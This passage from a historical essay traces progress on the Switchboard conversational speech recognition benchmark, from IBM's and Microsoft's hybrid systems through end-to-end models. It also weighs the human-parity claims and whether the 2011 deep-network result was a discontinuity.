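Without the older components, the system depended heavily on data. Trained on the 300 hours of Switchboard, it had an error rate of 25.9% on the whole of Hub5'00, no better than the Gaussian mixtures of Veselý and colleagues (25.8%). With the Fisher recordings added, for 2,300 hours in total, the rate was 16.0%. The second version also averaged the outputs of four somewhat larger networks, so the additional speech does not explain the whole difference. The Baidu group spread the work over several graphics processors and could go through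 all 2,300 hours of speech in a few hours.

Hannun and colleagues called 16.0% the best published result on the full test, which was true only because IBM had not published a CallHome figure for its joint network. Saon and colleagues later reported that figure as 19.1%. Averaged with the network's 10.4% on SWB, it gives about 14.8%, and the IBM network used roughly an eighth as much training speech as the Baidu system of Hannun and colleagues. On SWB alone, the Baidu system's error rate was 12.6%, the same as that of Veselý and colleagues. In 2014 a group could therefore reach about the same accuracy with a simple design and a great deal of speech, or with 300 hours of speech and the techniques of the Gaussian period.

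### IBM's 8.0% in 2015

IBM combined the elaborate design with the larger training set. It trained its 2015 recogniser on 1,975 hours of speech: 1,698 from Fisher, 262 from Switchboard and 15 from CallHome. The table breaks down the improvement since the 2014 system.

| System | SWB | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plain and convolutional network, 262 hours (2014) | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| Plain and convolutional networks with averaged scores, 1,975 hours | 9.6% | 16.3% |
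| Recurrent network in place of the plain one | 9.4% | 16.1% |
| The two networks joined and retrained | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Larger 4-gram language model | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| Exponential language model added | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Neural language models added | 8.0% | 14.1% |

The additional speech accounts for most of the acoustic model's gain. It removed 8% of the errors on SWB and 15% on CallHome, which is less like the Switchboard recordings. Some of this reduction came from using more tied states, which the additional speech made possible. A plain network trained frame by frame had an error rate of 12.0% with 16,000 states, 11.7% with 32,000 and 11.9% with 64,000.

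The recurrent network processes six overlapping windows of sound in order, carrying information from each to the next. Together the windows cover the same 11 frames that the plain network takes in at once, so a longer stretch of speech cannot explain the improvement. After sequence training, the recurrent network alone scored 9.9% on SWB, the plain one 10.3% and the convolutional one 10.4%.

IBM's researchers joined the recurrent and convolutional networks, setting the initial weights so that the combined network matched the average of the two networks' scores. Further sequence training could then only improve the training objective or leave it unchanged. This lowered the error rate by 0.1 points on SWB and 0.5 on CallHome.

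Improvements to the language model lowered the SWB rate by 1.3 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop since 2014. On CallHome they accounted for 1.5 of the 5.0 points. The old model predicted each word from the three before it, using about 4 million stored word sequences. The new one used 37 million, drawn from newspaper and broadcast text as well as transcripts of telephone calls. Switching to it lowered the SWB rate by 0.5 points, though 0.1 to 0.2 of that came from a more thorough search. The recogniser then rescored its lattices with an exponential model, which groups similar words into classes, and with two neural networks that predict the next word. Language models of this kind would also have helped a Gaussian recogniser, so this part of the progress did not depend on the acoustic network of 2011.

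Saon and colleagues also tried maxout units, which output the larger of two weighted sums, with a dropout rate that decreased during training. With 262 hours of training speech, these changes lowered the plain network's error rate from 11.9% to 11.0%. Combining the plain and convolutional networks showed a smaller improvement, from 10.5% to 10.2%. The 8.0% result does not include these changes because IBM had not yet trained such networks on the full 1,975 hours.

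IBM had a large lead. Saon and colleagues list no other group's system with an SWB error rate below 12.6%. A Microsoft system trained on Switchboard, Fisher and other recordings had 13.1%. IBM's recogniser still depended on Gaussian mixtures for its frame labels, fMLLR transformations and i-vectors. Saon and colleagues expected recognisers to match human accuracy within a decade.

An error rate of about 8% did not require a very large set of recordings. In 2016 Medennikov, Prudnikov and Zatvornitskiy, of the Speech Technology Center and ITMO University in Russia, reached 7.8% on SWB with only the 300 hours of Switchboard as training speech. They made altered copies of the recordings to get more varied examples, used features adapted to each speaker, and combined plain networks with recurrent ones that processed each utterance in both directions. They then rescored the transcripts with recurrent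 language models.

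## Human-level claims and the benchmark since 2016

From 2015 to 2021, the word error rate fell from 8.0% to 4.3% on the SWB calls and from 14.1% to 6.8% on CallHome. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had matched professional transcribers. IBM disagreed, because the transcribers it hired made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers.

| System | SWB | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2015 | 8.0% | 14.1% |
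| IBM, 2016 | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft, 2017 | 5.1% | – |
| IBM, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

All six systems were trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech, mostly from the Fisher corpus, so the progress did not come from more training data.

### Combined networks and neural language models

*The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) describes a recogniser that averaged the scores of three networks. One was a recurrent network similar to that of 2015, but with maxout units. Another was a convolutional network with ten layers of small filters, a design from image recognition. Two layers of 3-by-3 filters cover the same 5-by-5 patch of the input as a single 5-by-5 filter, but they use 18 weights instead of 25 and apply a nonlinear function twice instead of once.

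The third was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. In an ordinary recurrent network, new input partly overwrites the memory at every step, so information from many frames ago tends to fade. An LSTM adds a memory cell c with the update

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here gₜ is new content computed from the current input and the previous output, and fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes at each step. When fₜ is close to 1 and iₜ is close to 0, the cell keeps its content almost unchanged. IBM's LSTM was bidirectional, meaning it processed the speech forwards and backwards.

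With the same small language model, error rates on SWB were 9.3% for the recurrent network, 9.4% for the convolutional network and 9.0% for the LSTM. Averaging the three models' scores lowered the rate to 8.6%, compared with 9.3% for the 2015 acoustic model. A larger vocabulary and better language models then lowered it to 6.6%. The acoustic and language models each contributed about half of the 1.4-point improvement over the 2015 system.

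Frank Seide and Dong Yu, two of the three researchers who wrote the 2011 paper, were on the Microsoft team that reached 5.8%. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016) describes the team's system, which combined bidirectional LSTMs with three kinds of convolutional network. One of these, a residual network, had 49 layers of weights. Its shortcut connections add the input of each group of layers to that group's output. During training, error signals can also travel through these shortcuts, so they fade less on the way to the lower layers than they did in the networks of 2011.

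The team also improved the LSTMs by treating the 512 units of a layer as the pixels of a 16-by-32 image and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels during training. This reduced errors by 5% to 10%.

Neural language models had a larger effect. Unlike a trigram model, an LSTM language model can use all the earlier words of the utterance. Microsoft trained some models to predict each word from the words before it and others from the words after it, then added their log probabilities. Rescoring with these models reduced the residual network's error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. Combining the transcripts of several recognisers gave the final 5.8%.

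Training these networks on a single graphics processor would have taken many weeks or months. In 2011, using several servers had been impractical because they would have needed to exchange too much data after every mini-batch. By 2016 the Microsoft group had cut the amount of data 32-fold by rounding each proposed weight change to a single bit and adding the rounding error to the next change. Training on 2,000 hours of speech then took one to three weeks.

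IBM's next system had an error rate of 5.5%, as Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. The system combined two LSTMs with a residual network. The largest improvement to the LSTMs, from 7.7% to 7.2%, came from giving them both speaker-adapted features and the sound's energies in separate frequency bands as input. Rescoring with an exponential language model and five neural ones lowered the combined system's rate from 6.7% to 5.5%.

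Microsoft regained the lead in August 2017 with an error rate of 5.1%. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) attributes the gain to many small changes. One was a language model that used the whole conversation up to that point, including the other speaker's words. This reduced perplexity from 44.6 to 35.0 when the model used the correct earlier words, and to 37.9 when it used the recogniser's transcript of them. Although the model predicted words much better, the error rate of one recogniser fell only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

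In the 2017 system, neural language models cut each component recogniser's errors by 22% to 25%. Combining the components cut errors by only a few per cent more. The best component had an error rate of 5.4%, though it was itself a combination of several networks.

### How accurate people are

All the estimates of human accuracy compare one human transcript with another, so they measure disagreement with a reference that may itself contain mistakes.

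Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, which Lippmann took from a 1996 personal communication. This was the average error rate of Switchboard transcripts made by court reporters and temporary workers. Linguists and speech scientists had checked more than 14,000 words of the transcripts, listening repeatedly to both sides of each conversation and voting on difficult passages. The Hub5'00 test did not yet exist, so the figure is for other calls.

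Microsoft measured human accuracy on the Hub5'00 test calls. The company regularly sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm, and one week the researchers added the test calls to the work list without comment. One person transcribed each segment and a second corrected the result. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on SWB and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's recogniser. The difference on SWB is about 20 words out of 21,400 and is not statistically significant.

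IBM asked the Australian company Appen to transcribe the calls more carefully. Three transcribers, chosen for their past work and familiar with the conventions of the reference transcripts, each transcribed every call, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked the results. The first pass took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. The table gives the error rates after checking.

| Transcriber | SWB | CallHome |
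|---|---|---|
| First | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Second | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Third | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |

IBM measured human accuracy by the error rates of the second transcriber, the best of the three, which were 5.1% on SWB and 6.8% on CallHome. It concluded that its recogniser, at 5.5% and 10.3%, had not matched this. Choosing the best of three people by their score on the test favours the humans. The average of the three was 5.3% on SWB and 7.4% on CallHome. Microsoft's 5.1% in August 2017 was better than this average on SWB, but Microsoft published no CallHome result for that system.

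Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo, two members of the Microsoft team, accepted that IBM had made the more thorough attempt to find the limit of human accuracy. They point out in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that even more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss their disagreements, would probably do better, which leaves no obvious point at which to stop. They also cite an earlier Linguistic Data Consortium study in which very careful transcripts of the 2003 test calls differed from one another by 4.1% to 4.5%, and quick ones by 9.6%. Microsoft's claim therefore holds for ordinary commercial transcription, but not for the best that people can do.

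People and the machine made similar mistakes in their transcripts. Both most often got short words such as "I", "and" and "it" wrong, and they usually had trouble with the same calls. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of transcripts with errors and asked which one a person had made. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

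Microsoft's recogniser confused "uh" with "uh-huh" more often than the human transcribers did, 29 times on SWB compared with 4. Speakers use "uh" to hold their turn, while listeners use "uh-huh" to encourage the other person to go on. The 2017 system included a correction for this mistake.

### Why CallHome stayed harder

IBM's 2017 recogniser made about 50% more errors than the best human transcriber on CallHome, but only 8% more on SWB. Saon and colleagues thought the recogniser had an unfair advantage on SWB because it had trained on speech from most of the speakers, some of them in as many as eight conversations. CallHome's speakers do not overlap with Switchboard's in this way, and its calls are between family members, who talk more casually than strangers do. Almost none of IBM's training speech came from such calls.

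Stolcke and Droppo tested the first explanation by separating the four SWB speakers who were not in the training data from the 36 who were. The recogniser's error rate was 7.5% for the four and 5.9% for the 36, which is consistent with IBM's explanation. However, human transcribers, who had not been trained on any of the voices, showed almost the same difference, with 7.7% and 6.0%, so the four speakers were probably just harder to understand. The results show no sign of a large familiarity effect, though four speakers are too few to rule out a small one.

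Some CallHome recordings also have more than one person on the same end of the line, but the recogniser treated each end as a single speaker. For two of these additional speakers, Microsoft's error rates were 37.5% and 64.7%. Relatives also mention people and events unknown to outsiders. One caller talked about someone called Bentsy, a name that IBM's best transcriber repeatedly wrote as "Benji" and Microsoft's as "Bensi".

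Context probably explains much of the difference between the two human error rates on CallHome. Microsoft's transcribers, like the recogniser, worked from short segments of one side of the line, whereas IBM's could listen to the whole conversation. Microsoft's transcribers left out the word "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

### End-to-end recognition

The systems of 2016 and 2017 were still hybrids. An end-to-end recogniser, like the one in *Deep Speech*, turns sound into text with a single network. In 2016 Saon and colleagues judged that end-to-end systems were still less accurate than hybrids. They expected further progress on Switchboard to be much harder, and thought it would probably take a breakthrough in end-to-end models and far more training data.

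The breakthrough came without the additional data. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, used networks with two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts the audio into a sequence of vectors h₁, h₂, and so on, at about 25 per second. The decoder writes the transcript one piece at a time, where a piece is a common word or part of a word. Before writing piece n, it computes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors:

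cₙ = Σₜ αₙₜ hₜ

The weights αₙₜ add up to 1, and the network computes them afresh for each piece. They are large for the part of the audio where the next piece is likely to be, a mechanism called attention. The decoder uses cₙ and the pieces already written to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The probability of the whole transcript w is the product

P(w | x) = Πₙ P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, x)

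Training raises this probability for the correct transcripts. The attention weights align the sound with the text, so training needs no frame labels, and the spelling pieces make a lexicon unnecessary.

Some of the encoders were LSTMs and others were conformers, which alternate convolution with self-attention, a form of attention in which each position in the sequence draws on all the others. A decoder learns which words tend to follow each other, so it contains a language model of its own, but only from the transcripts of the training speech. A separate language model can still help, provided that the recogniser does not count the same information twice. The IBM researchers therefore scored transcripts with

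[P(w | x) / P_internal(w)] × P_LM(w)

where P_internal approximates the language model inside the decoder and P_LM is the separate one. This is the scaled likelihood of 2011 applied to whole transcripts instead of single tied states. It lowered the error rate by 0.2 to 0.3 points with 300 hours of training speech. It did not help with 2,000 hours, because both language models had then learned from the same transcripts.

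One conformer trained on 2,000 hours, with no separate language model, had an error rate of 4.7% on SWB and 7.6% on CallHome. This single network was more accurate than Microsoft's large combination of 2017. Combining four networks and adding separate language models lowered the error rates to 4.3% and 6.8%. The combination ran at 0.4 times real time on one graphics processor, so it could transcribe a five-minute call in two minutes, compared with nearly 27 hours for Cambridge's 2002 system.

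A combination trained on only the 300 hours of Switchboard had word error rates of 5.0% and 10.0%. On the FSH calls, the main test of 2011, its rate was 6.0%, compared with 18.5% for the 2011 network. Both were trained on about the same recordings, so better methods had removed two-thirds of the errors.

### Doubts about the 4.3%

Tüske and colleagues wrote that they had practically reached the limit of the benchmark. Their error rate on SWB was below IBM's human error rate of 5.1%, but they urged caution because most of the speakers appear in the training data, they had tuned the recogniser's settings on Hub5'00, and the human error rate may be too high. The table compares their best system with IBM's human transcribers on other NIST tests as well.

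| Test | Best human transcriber | IBM, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, SWB | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Hub5'00, CallHome | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| NIST 2002 | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| NIST 2003 | 4.5% | about 6.6% |
| NIST 2004 | 4.7% | 5.2% |

The 6.6% figure is the plain average of the two halves of the 2003 test. The recogniser equalled or beat the human transcriber only on Hub5'00, the test used for tuning. On the other three, it made between 5% and about 45% more errors. Tuning therefore explains the lead on SWB at least as plausibly as familiar speakers do, especially since the CallHome result also looks better than those on the later tests.

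In their 2015 paper, Saon and colleagues forecast that recognisers could match human accuracy within a decade. By the human error rates that IBM later obtained, recognisers did so on SWB in two years and on CallHome in six, but have not yet done so on the other tests in the table. The forecast was too cautious about the time, and the IBM group was wrong to expect that it would need several orders of magnitude more training data. Its benchmark for human accuracy in 2015 was Lippmann's 4% error rate, which even the 2021 system did not quite reach, but that figure was for different calls.

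At error rates this low, mistakes in the reference transcripts matter. In 2022 the speech company Mod9 Technologies hired a linguist to check the references for the SWB calls. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. Most of the changes involved contractions. The software that prepared the references had turned every "I'm" into "I am", so one misrecognised word could count as two errors. The new references use whichever form the speaker said, and the new scoring rules ignore hesitations and words such as "uh-huh".

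The researchers then rescored the 2021 IBM system and several commercial recognisers, and scored transcripts from three human transcription services. The table omits human transcripts without speaker labels, which needed a different scoring method.

| System or service | Original scoring | New scoring |
|---|---|---|
| IBM research system of 2021 | 4.63% | 2.30% |
| Microsoft Azure | 8.62% | 4.50% |
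| Amazon Transcribe | 8.25% | 5.01% |
| Google Cloud | 11.10% | 6.42% |
| TranscribeMe (human) | – | 4.33% |
| Rev (human) | – | 4.84% |

IBM's system made about half as many errors as the best human service. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the recognisers' transcripts, so the new references probably did not favour the machines. IBM's system did have other advantages. It had been trained on other calls by most of the same speakers, and it received the audio already cut into utterances, whereas the commercial recognisers had to find the utterances in five-minute recordings. When Azure was given the same cuts, its error rate fell to about 4.0%.

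Part of the human error rate also came from leaving words out, such as the repetitions of a stutter. About 97.5% of the words that TranscribeMe's transcribers wrote down were correct, compared with 96.4% for Azure and 98.1% for IBM. The human services cost $0.79 to $2.75 a minute, while the commercial recognisers cost 3 to 7 cents.

Faria and colleagues also measured oracle error, the error rate that remains if someone who knows the correct transcript picks the best of the recogniser's alternatives. Their recogniser, an ordinary Kaldi system, had an error rate of 5.9%. Choosing the best of up to 1,000 transcripts of each utterance reduced this to 1.1%. They then divided utterances into short phrases and listed the alternatives for each phrase separately, which allows many more combinations. This method, together with a more thorough search and the addition of 28 missing words to the vocabulary,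 reduced the oracle error to 0.18%, or roughly 40 words in the whole test.

A real recogniser has to choose without knowing the correct words, and a long enough list of alternatives will contain almost anything. But half of the phrases had 14 alternatives or fewer, so the correct words were usually on a fairly short list. Most of the remaining difficulty on these calls is in choosing between candidates the recogniser has already found.

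### Conversational speech in 2025 and 2026

Faria and colleagues still listed 4.3% as the best published result in 2022. Researchers have continued to use Hub5'00 since then, though now, it seems, mainly to compare methods under fixed conditions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Unfolding A Few Structures for The Many* to test a way of making recognisers smaller. Their ordinary conformer, trained on 300 hours of Switchboard with one graphics processor, had error rates of 7.4% on SWB and 15.2% on CallHome. These rates are close to IBM's leading result of 2015, which came from several combined models trained on nearly seven times as much speech. A version with half as many layers, each used twice, had about a third fewer weights and did equally well (7.3% and 14.9%). This kind of comparison does not depend on whether the test can still distinguish the best recognisers from people.

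General speech models learn from much more varied recordings. IBM's Granite-speech connects a speech encoder to a large language model, a network trained on text to predict the next word (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025). The encoder, a conformer, processes the audio. An adapter condenses the result to ten vectors per second that the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the transcript. Switchboard, Fisher and CallHome supplied about 2,300 of the roughly 60,000 hours of speech used to train the released models. The published comparisons cover nine test sets, including audiobooks, parliamentary speeches and meetings, but not Hub5'00, although several of the researchers had worked on IBM's Switchboard systems.

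The larger Granite model had an error rate of 1.5% on clearly read audiobooks. On recordings of meetings, its error rate was 9.2% when each person wore a microphone and 26.1% with a single distant microphone. A language model can't fully make up for sound that the speech encoder fails to capture, and it helped less with the distant microphone. The encoder alone had error rates of 11.3% and 29.0%, so adding the language model removed 19% of the errors with close microphones and 10% with the distant one.

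Newer systems use language models in more ways. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a recogniser that can also take a list of expected names, a summary or an earlier exchange as input, which could help with a name like Bentsy. The recogniser had the lowest overall error rates among the systems its developers compared on public tests of English, Mandarin and Cantonese. They also tested it on long recordings, quiet or noisy speech, and the voices of children and older adults, which Switchboard represents poorly or not at all.

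Accuracy is still very low for some speakers. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current models on people who switch between English and Yoruba, a West African language, within an utterance. The word error rate was 67.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, 71.2% for OpenAI's Whisper and 73.5% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Granite-speech 4.1. The models got more than 96% of the Yoruba words wrong. Even on the English words, their error rates were between 33% and 46%, about the same as the best recognisers' rates on Switchboard in the mid-1990s.

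## One jump or several steps

In 2011, replacing Gaussian mixtures with a deep network removed about a third of the errors in an otherwise unchanged recogniser. No other single change in the published Switchboard results removed as large a share. But the error rates of the best systems did not drop in 2011, and their fastest sustained fall came between about 2014 and 2017. Researchers and commentators have described the result as a jump, the first of several steps, and a stage in a longer, more continuous improvement. Testing these descriptions requires a scale that makes improvements comparable across error rates from 43% down to 4.3%.

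### Error rates on a logarithmic scale

Measuring progress in percentage points makes later progress look slow, because a one-point drop removes about 2% of the errors when the error rate is 43% but 20% of them when it is 5%. Sarah Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, first concluded from raw accuracy that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a correction noting that the improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a jump in 2012.

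Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal relative reductions, so an error rate that falls by the same share every year appears as a straight line. Constantin (2017), in *More on Progress in Image Recognition*, considers this the more natural picture of progress. The scale also helps compare results on test sets of different difficulty. The 2011 network removed almost the same share of errors on FSH and SWB, although the Gaussian system's error rates on them were nearly 4 points apart.

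If the error rate goes from E₁ to E₂ in n years, the average yearly reduction is

1 − (E₂ / E₁)^(1/n)

The word error rate fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 8.0% in 2015, an average decrease of 16% a year, compounded.

| Period | WER | Yearly reduction | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% → 19.3% | 15% | Different calls at start and end |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% → 15.2% | 6% | SWB, then NIST's 2004 test |
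| 2011–2015 | 16.1% → 8.0% | 16% | SWB |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% → 5.1% | 20% | SWB |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% → 4.3% | 4% | SWB |

The 15% for 1995 to 2000 is probably too high because the test calls changed. Cambridge's 2000 system had an error rate of 35.0% on the 1998 test and 19.3% on SWB. If the 1995 calls were as hard as the 1998 calls, easier calls would account for about three-quarters of the fall in error rate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

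The 6% yearly reduction for 2000 to 2004 is probably too low, because recognisers make more errors on the 2004 test than on SWB. Saon and colleagues measured error rates of 7.2% on SWB and 10.1% on the 2004 test for one of IBM's 2017 networks. IBM's 2021 system had rates of 4.3% and 5.2%. If the ratio between the two tests was similar in 2004, the winning Gaussian system would have had an error rate of roughly 11% to 12.5% on SWB, and the yearly reduction would be 10% to 13%.

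Comparing systems on the same calls avoids this problem. Cambridge's error rate fell from 39.5% to 35.0% in the 18 months to March 2000 and, on a different set of calls, from 19.3% to 16.4% over the next two years. Chen and colleagues report that the best result on the 2003 test then fell from 20.4% to 16.1% between spring 2003 and the October 2004 evaluation. Together these steps removed 41% of the errors in about five years, or 10% a year. This is probably the best estimate of how fast the leading groups improved with Gaussian mixtures, although it leaves out the year between the 2002 and 2003 evaluations.

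The low figure for 2017 to 2021 may partly reflect faults in the test itself. Faria and colleagues lowered the error rate of IBM's 2021 system from 4.63% to 2.30% by correcting the reference transcripts and the scoring rules. That is as large a proportional reduction as all the progress from 2011 to 2015. If such faults contributed about 2.3 points to the rates of both 2017 and 2021, the remaining errors fell from 2.8% to 2.0%, or by 8% a year instead of 4%. Progress did slow after 2017, but perhaps by less than the table suggests.

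### The 2011 result in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, measures in years how abrupt an advance was. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same advance, then subtracts the years that passed since the previous data point. A result of ten years or more counts as a substantial discontinuity, and a hundred or more as a large one.

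The number of years is the drop in the logarithm of the error rate divided by its average yearly fall in the earlier period. For FSH, the drop is ln(27.4 / 18.5), or 0.393. From 2000 to 2004 the logarithm fell by an average of 0.0597 a year, which gives 0.393 / 0.0597, or 6.6 years. The table repeats this calculation for other baselines and other estimates of the earlier pace, without yet subtracting the years that passed.

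| Comparison | WER | At 6% a year (2000–04) | At 10% a year (same calls) | At 15% a year (1995–2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted mixtures and network, FSH | 27.4% → 18.5% | 6.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Unadapted mixtures and network, SWB | 23.6% → 16.1% | 6.4 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Adapted mixtures and network, SWB | 20.4% → 15.5% | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| Microsoft's best mixtures and adapted network, FSH | 18.6% → 16.9% | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |

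Without adaptation, the network's 18.5% on FSH was about one month ahead of Microsoft's best Gaussian system, even at the slowest pace.

No figure in the table reaches ten years, and subtracting the elapsed time lowers them all. The Gaussian recogniser in the main comparison used BMMI, a method from 2008, and subtracting the time since then reduces the 6.6 years to about 3.5. Measured against the best systems, no years remain, because the network did not beat IBM's result from 2004, seven years earlier. Under AI Impacts' rules, an advance that only makes up for a period without progress is not a discontinuity.

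The choice of scale makes little difference. At the 2000 to 2004 pace, the drop on SWB equals 7.3 years of progress if the error rate (E) is measured in percentage points, 6.4 years if measured by its logarithm, and 5.6 years if measured by its reciprocal (1 / E).

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports similar results for the best-known success of deep learning. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, the network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images. Every other entry since the contest began in 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend in error rate, 4 years ahead using the logarithm of the error rate and 6 using its reciprocal, though the trend covered only two years. It made at least 34% fewer errors than any rival, about the same reduction as Microsoft's 33%. But AlexNet has a stronger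 claim to have broken a record, because it was compared with other groups' best entries, whereas Microsoft's 33% is relative to its own recogniser without speaker adaptation.

The ten-year threshold is demanding. In a field where errors fall by 10% a year, a system would have to remove 65% of them at once to reach it. The method was also meant for much larger events. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten advances, from many technologies, that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress. The 2011 result is much smaller and fails the test, but it may still be unusual by the standards of speech recognition.

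### The case for a single jump

Constantin states this reading most directly, writing in a survey that the 2011 network "produced a discontinuity in performance". Constantin found that deep learning broke the earlier trend in speech and image recognition, but found no clear break in chess, Go or most language tasks, and suggests that deep learning may be best suited to sensory data.

The controlled comparison is the strongest evidence for a jump. Replacing one component with the network removed a third of the errors, while few single methods of the Gaussian period had removed much more than a tenth. The network still made about a quarter fewer errors when both recognisers adapted to the speaker, so a weak baseline does not fully explain the jump.

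Li Deng of Microsoft Research, who had worked on the voice-search experiment, emphasises that the advantage grew with the amount of training speech. In *From Speech Recognition to Language and Multimodal Processing* (2015), he calls this a kind of improvement "not seen in the ASR history" (ASR is automatic speech recognition). His slides *Industrial Impact of Deep Learning* (2014) give the relative gains as about 10% on TIMIT with 3 hours of speech, 20% on voice search with 24 to 48 hours, and 30% on Switchboard with 309 hours.

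The error rates on the slides give relative reductions of 6%, 17% and 33%, so the gain grew even faster than the rounded figures suggest. But the three experiments differ in much more than the amount of training data. Their error rates count wrong phones, wrong sentences and wrong words respectively. The networks for the two larger tasks predicted tied triphone states, while the TIMIT network predicted plain phone states. The TIMIT baseline was a model of how speakers produce sounds rather than a Gaussian mixture. Deng describes the training data as spanning close to four orders of magnitude, but 3 and 309 hours are only two apart. The pattern suggests that more data caused the larger gains, but it does not establish this.

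Some of the researchers behind the result ranked an older advance above it. Hinton and colleagues, including Deng and Yu, wrote in 2012 that the "biggest single advance" was the expectation-maximization algorithm for training hidden Markov models, introduced nearly four decades earlier.

### The case for the first of several steps

Seide told Chang in 2011 that the results were "just a beginning". Hinton and colleagues saw no reason to think that researchers had already found the best hidden units, network designs or training methods, so they predicted that the gap between networks and Gaussian mixtures would keep growing for some time.

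The gap between networks and Gaussian mixtures grew after 2011. With about 300 hours of training speech and adaptation to the speaker, networks made 24% fewer errors than mixtures on SWB in 2011 and 32% fewer in 2013. By 2021 IBM had reached an error rate of 5.0% with the same 300 hours, 73% below the 18.6% of the best adapted mixtures of 2013. This last comparison overstates the networks' advantage, because hardly anyone was still improving Gaussian systems and the 2021 system also had better language models.

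Deng's retrospective shows why further steps were likely. It describes three features of the early networks as "kluges", or makeshift solutions:

- A fixed window of frames took the place of a real model of how speech changes over time. On TIMIT, windows of 11 to 25 frames caused errors on short vowels because they took in too much of the neighbouring sounds. Recurrent networks later removed the need for a fixed window.
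- Pretraining with Boltzmann machines soon became unnecessary as training sets grew.
- The network works upwards from the sound to the speech units, whereas Deng's earlier models worked downwards from the units to the sound. In 2015 Deng considered this the only one of the three that nobody had yet fixed.

Deng wrote of "huge progresses" since the first successes of 2009 to 2011. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), Awni Hannun likewise wrote that error rates had dropped dramatically "ever since" deep learning arrived.

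How much of the total improvement came in 2011 can be estimated by dividing one logarithmic fall by another. From the Gaussian baseline of 23.6% to Microsoft's 5.1% in 2017, the share is

ln(23.6 / 16.1) / ln(23.6 / 5.1) = 0.38 / 1.53 = 0.25

By this measure, a quarter of the progress came in 2011 and three-quarters in the following six years. But the systems compared are unequal, because the 5.1% system combined many networks, used neural language models and was trained on far more speech than the 2011 recognisers. Some of the later fall in error rate therefore came from additions that already existed in 2011, which Seide's team had left out to keep their own comparison controlled.

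The network's share of the fall in error is smaller from other starting points. The adapted 2011 network accounts for a fifth of the fall from the adapted mixtures (20.4%) to IBM's 300-hour system of 2021 (5.0%). Its share of the fall from Microsoft's best Gaussian system (17.1%) to 5.1% is only 8%, though this comparison is unfair to the network, which was trained on much less speech. On any of these measures, most of the improvement came after 2011.

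None of the later steps was as large. Sequence training removed 11% of the errors in 2013. Rescoring with neural language models removed 23% of the errors of one Microsoft network in 2016, close to the 24% removed in 2011 by going from one hidden layer to seven. But the neural language models were a separate advance in deep learning, not a consequence of the 2011 network. The improvements fit the several-steps reading well, as long as the steps are not assumed to be equal.

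### The case for continuous progress at a changing pace

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. His example from speech recognition is a DARPA competition in the 1970s, in which hidden Markov models beat systems with hand-written knowledge of words, phones and the vocal tract. Sutton calls deep learning "the most recent step in this consistent direction", since it relies even less on human knowledge and uses more computation and training data.

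Some of the Switchboard results support this. The 2011 network made HLDA redundant and VTLN less useful, and by 2021 recognisers had also dropped the pronunciation lexicon, the tied states and the frame labels. But Sutton's claim is about the direction of change rather than its speed, and he calls the resulting systems "dramatically better", so the essay is compatible with a large jump.

A column in the online magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, makes the stronger claim of a "steady increase" in performance, which it attributes to intensive research, better algorithms, more data and better hardware. But the yearly rates are far from steady, ranging from 4% to 20%. After correcting for changes of test, the variation is smaller but still there.

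A longer comparison on the same calls gives more support to the view that progress was gradual. IBM's 2004 Gaussian system had error rates of 16.1% on the 2003 test and 15.2% on the 2004 test. IBM's 2021 system had about 6.6% and 5.2%. These are average reductions of 5% and 6% a year over 17 years, slower than the Gaussian systems' 10%. Saon and colleagues returned to the old tests in 2017 and pointed out that nobody had used them for more than a decade, so gains on them were likely to reflect real progress rather than tuning.

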